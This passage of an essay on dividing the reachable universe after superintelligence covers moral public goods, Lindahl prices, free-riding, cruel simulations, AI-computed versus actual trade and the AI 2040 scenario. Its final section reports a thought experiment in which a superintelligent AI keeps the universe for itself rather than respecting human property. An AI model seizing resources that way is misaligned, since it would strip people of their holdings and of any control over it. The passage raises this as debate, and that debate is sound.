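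Markets also lose their guarantee of efficiency. The proof for competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI) assumed that Ana could be better off only with a bundle she couldn't afford before. But she would also be better off with the same bundle if Ben stopped torturing people. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, confirm that the efficiency theorem generally fails for people who care about others. They also show that if other people's holdings don't affect which goods a person wants to buy, she behaves in a market exactly as if she cared only about her own consumption. In that case, an AI that inferred Ana's preferences from her purchases would not detect her horror at the torture.

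### A million galaxies

The million galaxy owners described earlier have the opposite problem, since each would like the others to do more of something. In Forethought's figures, each owner values copies of her own life a thousand times as much as a good that everybody values, such as civilizations of happy people, and places practically no value on anyone else's copies. If a galaxy of her own copies is worth 1 to her, a galaxy of the shared good is worth 0.001, no matter who owns that galaxy. The table shows what she gets.

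| | All the others buy copies | All the others fund the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| She buys copies | 1 | 1,001 |
| She funds the shared good | 0.001 | 1,000 |

She does better by buying copies, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, everyone gets 1, but they would each get 1,000 if they all switched.

Two owners can't start the switch by trading with each other. If Ana and Ben both funded the shared good, each would give up 1 and get 0.002. A deal benefits its members only if more than a thousand owners join. "Trade until no further exchange helps" therefore has to include exchanges among very large groups. Otherwise, trading will stop immediately and leave a million galaxies full of copies.

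Paul Christiano calls such a good a *moral public good*. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962, in a passage that Forethought quotes. He wrote that poverty distressed him but that he "benefited equally" whether he or someone else paid to relieve it. He thought many people might give on condition that everyone else did.

### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought's second model adds ordinary comforts. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, so each has $10,000, and every good costs $1 per unit. A person's utility is

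√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x* is what she spends on basic goods for herself, *y* is what she spends on copies, and *g* is what the whole world spends on the shared good. The square root means that each extra dollar she spends on basic goods adds less than the one before.

1. The next dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*). This falls to 0.025 when *x* is $400, so a person acting alone spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies.
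2. A dollar she gives to the shared good on her own adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so she gives nothing.
3. If everyone has agreed to match her, her dollar brings ten billion dollars, which add 0.05.
4. That beats copies at 0.025, and it beats basics once she has spent $100 on them. She therefore gives $9,900 to the shared good.

| | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
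| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination changes nearly all of the spending, but the benefit is much smaller than in the million-galaxy case. Each person's utility roughly doubles, from 260 to 505. The result also depends on there being enough people. A dollar of copies is worth five billion times as much to its buyer as a dollar of the shared good, so four billion people would spend nothing on the shared good even with perfect coordination. Forethought thinks that ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible and that a few billion is somewhat plausible.

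### Preferences that change the result

In both models, people value copies and the shared good *linearly*, meaning the thousandth galaxy adds as much value as the first. Other preferences can give very different results, and Forethought works through several such preferences.

If people get tired of both goods, equal division without coordination can be the worst arrangement for the shared good. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, and everyone's utility is the square root of what they spend on themselves plus the square root of what the world spends on the shared good. Forethought's equations then give these shares:

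| Who decides | Galaxies for the shared good |
|---|---|
| 100 owners acting separately | 1 |
| One dictator | 50 |
| 100 owners who coordinate | 99 |

The dictator has far more than she needs and gives half away, whereas a hundred owners each want a good deal for themselves and leave the giving to the others. Anyone who favours equal division for the sake of shared ideals therefore has to care a great deal about how the owners will coordinate.

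Even when owners coordinate, they sometimes give less to a shared good than a dictator would. Suppose each person wants exactly one galaxy for herself and cares so little about the shared good that she wouldn't give up part of that galaxy even if the others matched her contribution. Eight people who own 100 galaxies between them would then keep one each and give 92 to the shared good, whether or not they coordinate, while a dictator with the same preferences would keep one and give 99.

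The effect of coordination also disappears if people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods whatever the price. Forethought thinks this describes most people today, who rarely give more to charity after learning that charities achieve more per dollar than they thought. But its derivation assumes that people value only their *own* spending on the good, which Forethought admits is then no longer really a public good. If people cared about the total, coordination would matter again. Suppose each of a million people would put 10 per cent of all resources into the shared good if she owned everything. They would put in 10 per cent of their resources if they coordinated, but only about one nine-millionth if they acted separately and counted on each other's contributions.

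Coordination also depends on people's values overlapping without being identical, since people with nothing in common have no deal to make and people with identical values don't need one. Even when their values partly overlap, people may settle on a narrower good than the one everybody shares. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as the universal good. A billion fellow nationalists can then offer a better deal than ten billion people of all nations, because the group is a tenth of the size but the good is worth a hundred times as much. People may also agree on something worthless or harmful, such as using the galaxies to punish wrongdoers excessively.

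### Personal prices for a shared good

The standard way to extend equal budgets to shared goods is *Lindahl equilibrium*, in which personal prices lead everyone to choose the same outcome. Foley defined it in 1970 and named it after Erik Lindahl. In the version that Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, use, each person has a budget and a personal price for every project, and three conditions must hold:

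1. Each person can afford the whole allocation at her own prices.
2. No other allocation that she could afford at those prices would be better for her.
3. For each project, everyone's prices for one unit add up to no more than the unit costs, and to exactly what it costs if the allocation includes any of that project.

Suitable prices are easy to find for the million owners. Each owner pays a millionth of a galaxy for every galaxy of the shared good, so the million payments cover its cost. She pays a full galaxy for each galaxy of her own copies, and nothing for anyone else's. With a budget of one galaxy, she can buy one galaxy of copies, worth 1 to her, or a million galaxies of the shared good, worth 1,000. Every owner therefore chooses the shared good, and their combined budgets pay for exactly a million galaxies of it.

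The prices adjust to what people value. If 100,000 of the owners don't care about the shared good, they pay nothing for it and keep their galaxies for copies, while the other 900,000 fund the shared good and get 900 each. If nobody values anything that anyone else values, each person spends her budget on her own project, and the result is equal division.

Kroer and Peters show that in a Lindahl equilibrium, each person does at least as well as she could by spending her own budget alone, and no group could spend its members' budgets in a way that all of them preferred. When projects can absorb any amount of money, the equilibrium also maximizes the product of utilities, as CEEI often does for private goods. It may not do so when a project can use only a limited amount, such as a rainforest that costs only so much to protect. Maximizing the product can then be unfair to some groups, while the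 equilibrium keeps its guarantees. Kroer and Peters found an efficient way to compute the equilibrium to any accuracy in such cases, which had been an open problem since 2016.

Envy is harder to define for public goods. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* observes that two people may contribute different amounts to the same public good, so it isn't clear what one would envy about the other. An owner who gave up her galaxy might resent a neighbour who contributed nothing and enjoys a galaxy of copies. By her own values, though, her position is worth 900, and the neighbour's would be worth 1 if nobody funded the shared good.

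### What a claimant who refuses receives

Free-riding might not be a problem for a trade that nobody carries out. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016) treats Lindahl prices as "purely hypothetical" and uses them only to find the allocation. An AI could do the same and then build the shared good in all million galaxies, so no owner could promise a galaxy and fail to deliver it.

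That deals with broken promises, but the AI still has to work out which trades people *would* accept, and that depends on what they would get by refusing. Suppose Ana refuses to give up her galaxy. The specification could treat her refusal in several ways:

- *The whole deal collapses.* Ana gets 1 by refusing and 1,000 by accepting, so she accepts, and so does everyone else.
- *The others go ahead without her.* Ana keeps her copies and enjoys what the others fund, for a total of 1,001. She refuses, but so does everyone else, and all of them end up with 1.
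- *The others go ahead as long as they still gain.* People leave until the agreement has only 1,001 members, because at that point one more departure would end it. Those members get 1.001 each. The other 998,999 owners get 2.001, and about 99.9 per cent of the galaxies fill up with copies.

The preferences, endowments and available trades are the same under each rule, but the result for each person ranges from 1 to 1,000. "Equal division followed by trade" doesn't specify which rule applies.

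Lindahl equilibrium contains an answer in its guarantees, which compare the allocation with what a person or group could fund from their own budgets if they got nothing from anyone else's. This assumption is close to letting the whole deal collapse. It would be wrong as a prediction, because Ana would still be glad about civilizations that other people fund. It is easier to defend as a stipulation, since nobody ends up with less than her own share was worth and most people end up with vastly more. But an AI that adopts it can't truthfully claim that Ana would have agreed in any situation she was likely to face. The AI is making her contribute to something she values because otherwise everyone would lose it.

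Ana could also change her own values before the AI computes anything. If she no longer cared about the shared good, her Lindahl price would drop to zero and she would keep her galaxy. Judged by her original values, she would have 1,001. Forethought raises this problem for voluntary contracts, and it applies equally to a computed trade. Perfect mind-reading would not prevent it, because she would not be lying about her values. The AI could announce that it will use the values people held before they knew about the division, if it can find out what those were. Forethought worries that this only starts a race in which people try to commit to new values before anyone can commit to ignoring the change.

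Ana might still switch if she thinks the other owners reason much as she does and so will probably switch if she does. Under *evidential decision theory*, she should take this into account even though her choice doesn't cause theirs. In the million-galaxy case, she should then switch if her switching raises each other owner's probability of switching by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Forethought mainly discusses this kind of cooperation for minds in distant parts of the universe, where no contract is possible. It works only for people who accept evidential decision theory and whose choices really are correlated.

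### Taxes and contracts

If people hold real shares and trade for themselves, the free-rider problem returns in full. Forethought considers voluntary contracts and finds most of them disappointing. In an *assurance contract*, people promise to pay only if enough others promise too. If the contract requires everyone to sign, one eccentric can block it by refusing. If 90 per cent is enough, each person hopes to be among the 10 per cent who don't have to pay.

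Forethought modelled the second kind. People decide at the same time whether to sign, and each signs with a probability that makes signing and refusing equally attractive. With 1,000 people who value a dollar of the shared good at 1 per cent of a dollar spent on themselves, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people and a value of 0.1 per cent, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. But if the value falls to 0.001 per cent, the chance of success falls to 0.001 per cent, even though success would give everyone $900 of benefit for each dollar they paid.

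Paying signers a small sum when a contract fails helps only slightly, because people free-ride in the hope that the contract will succeed. Matching donations requires someone to supply the matching money. Forethought also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato that for some kinds of one-shot scheme, no voluntary design can guarantee that everybody contributes. Schemes with many rounds, in which people can see who has paid so far, may do better, but Forethought has looked at them less closely.

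For now, Forethought prefers taxation in a world where many people hold power and vote on what the taxes pay for. A tax prevents free-riding because it doesn't require consent, but for the same reason it can leave some people worse off. Suppose 600,000 of the million owners care about one shared good and 400,000 care about another, each at the usual thousandth. If the majority taxes everybody to fund its own good, its members get 1,000 each and the minority gets nothing, when each of them would have had 1 alone. Lindahl prices would fund both goods in proportion, giving 600 to each member of the larger group and 400 to each member of the smaller. A government could imitate this by letting people direct their own taxes, but it would have to know what each person values, since anyone could get her money back by claiming to value only copies. An AI that could read people's values accurately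 would be much better placed to charge Lindahl prices than any existing tax office.

### Trade between different moral views

People can also gain from trade when they don't share a goal. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they consider much more important.

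Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both do better by sending the money to Oxfam, which they both support. A website called Repledge was going to arrange such trades for American political donations in 2012, but it went offline before making any. The same reasoning would apply to two owners who planned to use their galaxies to undo each other's work.

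Ord doubts that the gains could match those from ordinary trade, partly because these trades depend on trust. Paul has to trust that Victoria really donates and that she wouldn't have donated anyway. She can prove the first with receipts but not the second, which she may not know herself. An AI that understood both of them could help, but it would need a definite view of what each would have done without the deal. So even a trade between two friends raises the question of what a refuser receives.

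William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more optimistic in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), because they expect superintelligent AI to make contracts reliable and negotiation easy. If most people want a pleasant, familiar future and a minority of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians could take every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build one society that is both blissful and wise.

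Such deals work poorly between owners who value every additional galaxy equally and don't care where it is. If each owner has a different and very specific idea of the best use of matter, a mixture may be nearly worthless to both. Even a perfect mixture can at most double what two owners with a galaxy each get, and a hundredfold gain would require a use that was nearly ideal for a hundred different views. Owners with similar views may have the least to offer each other. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob want to devote resources to worshipping different gods, and Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can probably strike a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship serves both gods.

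Moral public goods are the exception. The million owners also valued every galaxy equally, but they gained a thousandfold because each cared a little about the same thing. If people in the future are very rich and have linear values, how much they can gain from trade therefore depends largely on whether they share some goal.

### Paying a cruel owner to stop

Ben's simulations of people in pain are a harder test. Suppose he values a galaxy of cruel simulations at 1 and a galaxy of harmless ones at 0.9. Each of the nine other owners values her own galaxy at 1 and loses 0.2 if Ben runs the cruel simulations.

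The other nine could give Ben part of their shares in return for stopping. He would accept a ninth of a galaxy, because 1⅑ galaxies of harmless simulations are worth 1 to him. Each of the nine would then give about 0.012 galaxies. But they would be willing to give up to 0.2 each, or 1.8 galaxies altogether, and the equal division doesn't prevent Ben from asking for nearly that much.

| | Ben | Each of the others |
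|---|---|---|
| Ben is cruel | 1 | 0.8 |
| They pay him the lowest price | 1 | 0.99 |
| They pay him the highest price | 2.52 | 0.8 |
| Cruelty is off limits | 0.9 | 1 |

He can also demand more when more people care about the cruelty. A million owners would together be willing to give about 200,000 galaxies to stop the same cruelty in one galaxy. Each contribution would benefit everyone who cares, so each owner would rather let the others contribute. If he becomes cruel only to get galaxies from them, he is making the kind of threat that fixed endowments were supposed to make useless.

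Ord accepts that moral trade can reward bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He isn't very worried, because people who noticed others doing this would stop making such offers. That reply works when people trade for themselves. But if an AI computes the trades under a fixed rule, nobody can withdraw the offer, and anyone who acquires a cruel taste before the computation can expect a payment.

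The others may also be unable to offer Ben enough to give up his cruelty. If a harmless galaxy were worth only 0.1 to him, he would need nine more to make up for the loss, and the others would offer at most 1.8. There would be no deal, and a galaxy full of people would be in pain. This outcome would be Pareto efficient, since any change that helped the others would make Ben worse off.

Giving everyone an equal budget to spend on whole outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* considers a town that must choose between two projects, each supported by half the residents. With equal budgets and personal prices, the town tosses a fair coin. If the two options are instead "Ben's galaxy is cruel" and "Ben's galaxy is harmless", and each of the ten people cares only about getting the outcome they prefer, the same calculation gives Ben a 10 per cent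 chance of cruelty. Setting the probabilities in proportion to support seems fair for a swimming pool and a library but monstrous for torture, and the method treats both cases the same way.

### Prohibitions and limits on a share

A simple prohibition would leave Ben 0.1 worse off and each of the others 0.2 better off. Ben doesn't agree to it, so it isn't a trade, and imposing it requires some authority over what owners do. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority with that authority might ban things it has little use for but a minority values above everything else. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this with current drug laws. Most rich countries have criminalized MDMA and psychedelics, which on a hedonist view may be among the best goods money can buy.

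The size of the onlookers' utility loss doesn't distinguish cruelty from things that merely offend people. If Ben filled his galaxy with monasteries of a faith the others detested, each of them could also lose 0.2 in utility. A rule that banned whatever lowered other people's utility by enough would ban the monasteries along with the torture. So would a rule that required Ben to buy everyone's permission. Banning torture while allowing the monasteries requires a reason that doesn't come from the onlookers' preferences, and the obvious one is that torture has victims.

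One can build that reason into the definition of a share. Ben would own a galaxy but never have the right to torture anyone in it, just as owning a house gives nobody the right to imprison the guests. The *AI 2040* scenario includes rules against slavery and torture along these lines. In the example, such a limit gives the same figures as a prohibition, but it differs in two ways. First, it applies before anybody trades, so the others don't have to compensate Ben for giving up torture. Second, it is part of the terms on which everyone holds their share, so a later majority can't add limits whenever it dislikes what a neighbour is doing.

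Everyone holds a galaxy on the same terms, so Ben's share is still equal, though he might object that the limit makes only him worse off. He gets less out of his galaxy because of what he happens to want. Defenders of equal resources already accept this when a person has expensive tastes, and it would be odd to be more generous towards cruel ones.

The stakes may be higher than the example suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that on many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. If a galaxy of torture is a hundred times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good, one owner who fills a galaxy with torture outweighs 99 whose galaxies flourish. On such a view, a rule that reliably prevents torture could matter more than all the gains from trade.

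A limit still has to specify which simulations it covers, and that depends on which of them can feel anything. A rule that covers too few would let Ben torture the rest, while one that covers too many might forbid a novelist's AI from imagining a sad character in detail. Treating the simulated people as claimants would help in clear cases. If Ben had to give every mind he created a minimum endowment and the right to leave, his victims would leave, and there would be no need to consider the others' disgust. But as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, people could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. Such minds would stay with Ben whatever he did to them, so the right to leave would not protect them.

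## Trade computed by an AI and trade carried out by people

The million galaxy owners who each cared a little about the same good did far better when an AI worked out their deal than when they had to arrange it themselves. That is one reason to prefer *hypothetical trade*, in which the AI predicts what people would exchange if they knew more, then pursues the result. The alternative is *actual trade*, in which the AI gives each person title to an equal share, protects it, and lets people sell, swap or keep it.

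Suppose Ana lives in a small flat and owns a distant galaxy. Someone offers her a house by the sea for the galaxy, and she wants the house. The AI predicts that after fifty years of study she would want the galaxy far more. Under hypothetical trade, she keeps the galaxy and stays in the flat, whereas under actual trade she gets the house and may regret it for a very long time. If the AI has misjudged her, hypothetical trade leaves her without the house and with a galaxy she will never care about.

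### Mistakes by people and mistakes by the AI

Suppose a million people get the same offer, and one in ten would choose badly. If they decide independently, about 100,000 of them make a mistake. Now suppose the AI decides for them, and its model of people has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error that makes it wrong about everyone, but is otherwise right. On average the AI chooses wrongly for 10,000 people, a tenth as many, but it could choose wrongly for all one million, which would practically never happen if people chose for themselves. Letting the AI decide is better if someone can notice the error and undo it, but otherwise it is a much worse gamble.

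People who make a bad sale notice, complain and warn their friends. But nobody carries out a hypothetical trade, so Ana might never learn that she could have had a house. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that even in the far future, after AI has transformed the economy, markets will still gather information and democratic institutions will still correct errors. The argument about errors is stronger than the one about information, which is weak against an AI that can read people's preferences accurately. An AI with a false picture of people may use that same picture to check its work. Human mistakes are not always independent either, since a million owners who hear the same sales pitch might all sell in the same month.

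If the AI showed people the trades it had worked out and let anyone refuse, that would solve the problem for Ana's house, but it would work badly for the good that a million owners share, because each owner gains by refusing while the rest go ahead. An AI that asked permission only for private exchanges would still rely on its own judgement in the deals where people have the most to gain.

### Consent and changes of mind

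Ana agrees to a trade if she sells her galaxy herself, but not if an AI exchanges it because it predicts she would, however good the prediction is. Dworkin made the general point in the 1970s against Rawls's imaginary agreement among citizens, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A defender of hypothetical trade can answer that doctors treat unconscious patients based on a guess about what they would want, but doctors guess because they can't ask the patient, whereas the AI can ask Ana.

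*In Defense of ASI Socialism* (Guthmann, 2026) would leave people out of the trading altogether. Just before superintelligence arrives, the state would take long-term control of all capital and pass it to an AI whose constitution requires it to give everyone good and roughly equal lives. The AI could run markets internally if they were useful. Guthmann compares people in this position to gorillas in a zoo, who get a fixed amount of food and otherwise live as they please, and argues that even 1 per cent of the output of a capitalist economy run by superintelligent machines would be plenty. One reader thought this sounded like enlightened despotism. Guthmann replied that extreme inequality could also leave people powerless, perhaps unable to afford to live on Earth. That is a fair objection to unequal ownership, but it doesn't show that people with equal shares would need a ruler.

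Idealized preferences add another difficulty, since a person who has thought for a thousand years may be a stranger to the person who started. Readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from July 2026, discussed this problem. One suggested that the AI should ask what Ana's future self would do if she were trying to help the present Ana, perhaps after the two had talked. The AI would act only where many simulated futures agreed. A future Ana who loves galaxies might still remember the flat and choose the house for the present Ana. Another reader proposed warning people whenever they would certainly wish later that they had been warned. This fits actual trade well, because it deals with much of Ana's ignorance but leaves her free to ignore the warning and decide for herself.

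People who trade for themselves can change their minds, but they have to buy back what they gave up. If Ana wants her galaxy back, its new owner may ask for ten houses. An AI could instead recalculate everyone's trades whenever preferences changed, but Ben, who received the galaxy, may have spent a century building there. People can't plan around an exchange that might not last, just as Lloyd's advocates found their insurance almost worthless once their contracts could be recalculated.

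Some people will try to make sure they never change their minds. A reader of *AI 2040* expected religious believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and expected the practice to spread as others copied it to show their loyalty. Another reader thought that few settlers would keep the same dogmas for more than a couple of thousand years, and suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. An AI working from idealized preferences could ignore a vow that rested on a mistake, but it would have to decide which vows rested on mistakes.

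### Who can manipulate the trade

When people carry out the trades themselves, manipulators would target the owners. A buyer with a very persuasive AI could use it to talk to every owner on Earth in one afternoon. Owners could have their own AI advisers, but a reader of *AI 2040* pointed out that AIs would then just try to persuade other AIs, and nobody knows whether that is easier to defend against.

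If an AI computes the trades people would make if they were better informed, no salesman can talk an owner like Ana into a deal, because she signs nothing. But someone could still manipulate the outcome through the definition of "better informed". An engineer who can build in the assumption that anyone who reflects for long enough will join a particular religion can give that religion a large part of the universe without persuading a single owner. Outsiders can also check a register of who owns what more easily than a simulation of what eight billion people would think. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion wanted any plan for the future to fit into a paragraph that a fairly smart person would recognize as fair, and admitted to having no such paragraph for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

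### Equal shares in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* contains the most detailed recent scenario in which people themselves trade from equal shares. The paper presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and people then divide up space. The division appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept it out of the main text because it feared that policymakers in Washington would find talk of auctioning galaxies too strange.

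Everyone receives an equal slice of the reachable universe and may sell it. In a comment on Guthmann's essay, Denkenberger estimates very roughly what one person would get: an Earth-sized part of a *Dyson swarm*, the cloud of solar collectors that people might build around the Sun, plus a star in the Milky Way and a galaxy. Several provisions limit or supplement the basic scheme:

- Universal rights apply everywhere, including rules against slavery and torture.
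- A plan in the epilogue gives 10 per cent of resources to people who behaved altruistically.
- The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic.
- It also considers releasing resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on.

Denkenberger would let people sell the three parts separately. A star typically takes thousands of years to reach, so many people would rather have more of the Dyson swarm. Those who care about the distant future could then buy most of the stars and galaxies. Ada and Ben gained from trade in the same way when they exchanged early energy for late energy.

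The scheme relies on AI judgement more than it first appears to. The supplement says that advanced AI may have to reflect for some time to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery. A reader asked why the negotiators wouldn't have AIs that good at philosophy settle all of morality before signing a treaty. One of the authors replied that people should mostly hand such questions to the AIs by then, and that the epilogue was a concrete sketch of what the AIs might recommend, but agreed that making AIs so competent at philosophy might be very difficult. If that effort fails, people with titles can still argue about what torture is, whereas an AI that has already computed everyone's idealized preferences has built its mistakes into the result.

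### Who would sell, and at what price

The reachable universe contains about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, and the world's assets were worth roughly $500 trillion in early 2026. If buyers valued all of space as highly as everything people now own, a galaxy the size of the Milky Way would cost about $25,000. The price could be much lower, since many people care little about places they will never see. It probably could not stay below about $250, because at that price 1 per cent of the world's assets would buy all of space, and whoever held power later would be tempted to declare the sale unfair and reverse it.

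With eight billion people, an equal share is 2.5 such galaxies, worth between $625 and $62,500 at these prices. Someone with $1 billion could buy the shares of 16,000 people at the high price or 1.6 million at the low one.

A reader of *AI 2040* doubted that most people would sell, or that there was enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the shares. People might keep a galaxy out of mild curiosity, or in the hope that new forms of life there would worship them. If everyone held out for $1 million, the shares would cost 16 times the world's present assets, so buyers could afford at most a sixteenth of them. If everyone accepted $1,000, all the shares would cost only 1.6 per cent of those assets. Whether the shares stay spread out therefore depends on how reluctant ordinary people are to sell something they have no immediate use for.

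In the scenario, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. This growth leaves people with little need to sell a galaxy to cover living expenses, but it also lets the richest buyers offer far more.

The same reader worried that religious fundamentalists and other fanatics would keep their shares, and so hold large parts of the universe. Another reader answered that the likely alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values should prevail, and that agreements to live and let live had ended many religious wars. This is a good argument for some division of the universe, but it supports an equal division only if the groups left with less would keep fighting.

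### What resale does to an equal start

Buyers in this market have unequal budgets, unlike Dworkin's castaways. *AI 2040* divides the galaxies equally but lets people pay for them with what they already own on Earth. If Ben has a million times as much money as Ana, he can buy the shares of everyone who needs cash. After enough sales, ownership of space will look much like ownership of Earth in the year of the division.

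Each of those sales may benefit both sides, so a defender can argue that no one has been wronged. One answer is that extra energy can lengthen a life, whereas a person who owns a thousand houses can't live in them all. A mind running on the energy of a thousand galaxies could live something like a thousand times as long as a mind with one. The seller with one galaxy left would still live far longer than anyone has so far, but the gap would be permanent, and its size would depend on who happened to be rich in one particular decade.

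Russia tried something similar to equal division followed by trade in 1992, when its government began giving nearly 150 million citizens vouchers with a face value of 10,000 roubles each, which they could exchange for shares in state companies or sell. Consumer prices rose more than twentyfold that year. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into investment funds that later failed, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry.

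Resale was only part of the reason. Most companies chose terms that let their own workers and managers buy 51 per cent of the shares, so outsiders with vouchers were competing for the rest. Some of the largest fortunes in oil and metals came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which the government borrowed from banks with shares as security and then didn't repay the loans. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented either. The Russian case is better evidence that people sell cheaply when they are short of money and can't judge what they hold. A large public dividend would help with the shortage of money, and a waiting period and honest AI advice would help people judge what they hold, but none of these measures would make the buyers' budgets equal.

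The prospect of resale could also do harm before the division happens. If money on Earth will buy galaxies, people have a reason to accumulate as much as they can before superintelligence arrives, and to oppose any safety measure that delays the division. The supplement to *AI 2040* describes a similar danger, that people who expect a division by bargaining power will compete for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. The tenth reserved for altruists gives people some reason to be generous instead, but probably not a strong one. Anyone who wants a galaxy can buy one or earn one by looking generous, and a test of altruism that people can't learn to pass is difficult to write.

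### Bans on sale

The simplest way to keep shares equal is to make them *inalienable*, so that owners cannot sell them, pledge them as security or lease them for a thousand years. Many countries forbid people to sell their organs, and nobody may sell themselves into slavery. If the galaxies a person owns determine how long that person lives, one can argue that people should not be allowed to sell them either.

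A complete ban on transfers would prevent large gains from trade. When Ana, Ben and Cat traded at public prices, their utilities rose from 8 each to 18, 9 and 9. Under a ban, all three would stay at 8, and Ana would lose more than half of the utility she could have had.

But Ana, Ben and Cat were exchanging one kind of space resource for another. A narrower rule could forbid only sales for money or property on Earth, which would keep all the gains in their example. It would hurt people who want nothing in space. Someone who would rather have a house than a galaxy couldn't trade one for the other, and couldn't mine the galaxy and send the output home, because much of the reachable universe is so far away that nothing sent back from it could ever reach Earth. People would also look for ways around the rule. Ben could offer Ana a very poor swap of galaxies, then give her a house the following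 week as undeclared payment.

*Splitting the Sun Equally* suggests that people who don't want to manage their share could also assign their energy entitlement to the project they like best. Building continent-sized habitats or making a planet habitable takes many people's entitlements, which each project would normally have to raise money to buy. Under this suggestion, people get no cash for their entitlements, so rich people can't buy them up, though the paper concedes that this gives up many of the advantages of a market. It might suit the million galaxy owners, who wanted to fund something together, but it wouldn't stop them from free-riding.

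### Later rounds

Another remedy is to leave most of space unallocated for now. One version would first distribute everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth, then let future competitions or civic processes assign each further shell of the same thickness. Successive shells have volumes in the ratio 1:7:19:37, and so on, so the first ten together contain a thousand times as much space as the first. Since the reachable universe extends for billions of light-years, the first round would allocate only a tiny fraction of it, and present wealth could buy no more than that fraction.

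Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delay for more general reasons, and recommends making new arrangements for governing the world explicitly temporary. Intelsat, the international satellite organization, is a modest precedent. Countries set it up in 1964 under interim agreements and made it permanent in 1973. Later rounds would let people correct mistakes made in earlier ones. They could also include people born after the first division, whom a single auction of everything leaves out.

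However, waiting prevents some trades. Ada can't swap late energy for Ben's early energy before she has received any. She could promise him her share of a later round, but if courts enforce such promises, rich people can buy up the later rounds in advance and the delay achieves little. So a rule of staged release also needs a ban on selling future shares.

A scheme that allocates resources in rounds also needs protection against the winners of earlier rounds, who may have enough resources to dominate later competitions or rewrite their rules. People who copy themselves quickly would gain too, unless their copies had to split a single share. A lottery, or an equal division among everyone alive at the time, would be harder to dominate than a contest.

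### Equal budgets for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply Dworkin's auction to AI agents. They suggest giving each person's agent the same starting budget in a virtual currency, so that the agents bid for resources with equal purchasing power.

Equal budgets stay equal only if people can't add to them. The paper distinguishes agent economies by how easily value moves between them and the human economy. If a rich user can buy more of the currency with dollars, the equal start is lost, just as it is when billionaires can buy galaxies. A closed currency for space would work like the narrower ban on sales. Everyone would receive the same amount, nobody could exchange it for anything on Earth, and trade in near and distant resources could continue.

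AI agents that trade for people also combine features of hypothetical and actual trade. Ana's agent has to predict what she wants, so it can be wrong about her. But each agent predicts for only one person, the exchanges really take place, and she can inspect the results and give it new instructions. Having many separate decisions provides less safety if all eight billion agents run on the same underlying model, because they may share the same mistake. An agent that negotiates better can also get more from the same budget, although this advantage is much smaller with public prices that apply to everyone than with private haggling.

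### Whether property would survive

Titles to galaxies are worth having only if someone respects them. In *On Owning Galaxies*, published in January 2026, Simon Lermen criticizes the idea that people will soon be able to exchange shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination. In a thought experiment added later, Lermen asks why a superintelligent AI would hand the universe to much less capable beings, who may one day replace it, when it could keep the universe and do as it prefers.

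Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that nobody gets anything if the AI is misaligned, but that it might not be. In published specifications, AI companies tell their models to serve users well and obey the law. If a superintelligence followed such a specification, governments and companies would ask it how to get safely through the transition, and it would tell them. Property might then survive because the people in charge benefit from it and nobody has time to design a replacement.

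Lermen objected that companies wrote these documents for chatbots. One of them tells the model not to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, which gives little reason to expect it to defend anyone's claim to a galaxy. Other readers thought that a company or its head might quietly change the instructions. One pointed out that in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario Alexander co-wrote, the committee overseeing the AI seems to replace the shareholders as the ruling class. Alexander replied that wealth still exists in that ending, although even the richest people rank below the few who control the AIs.

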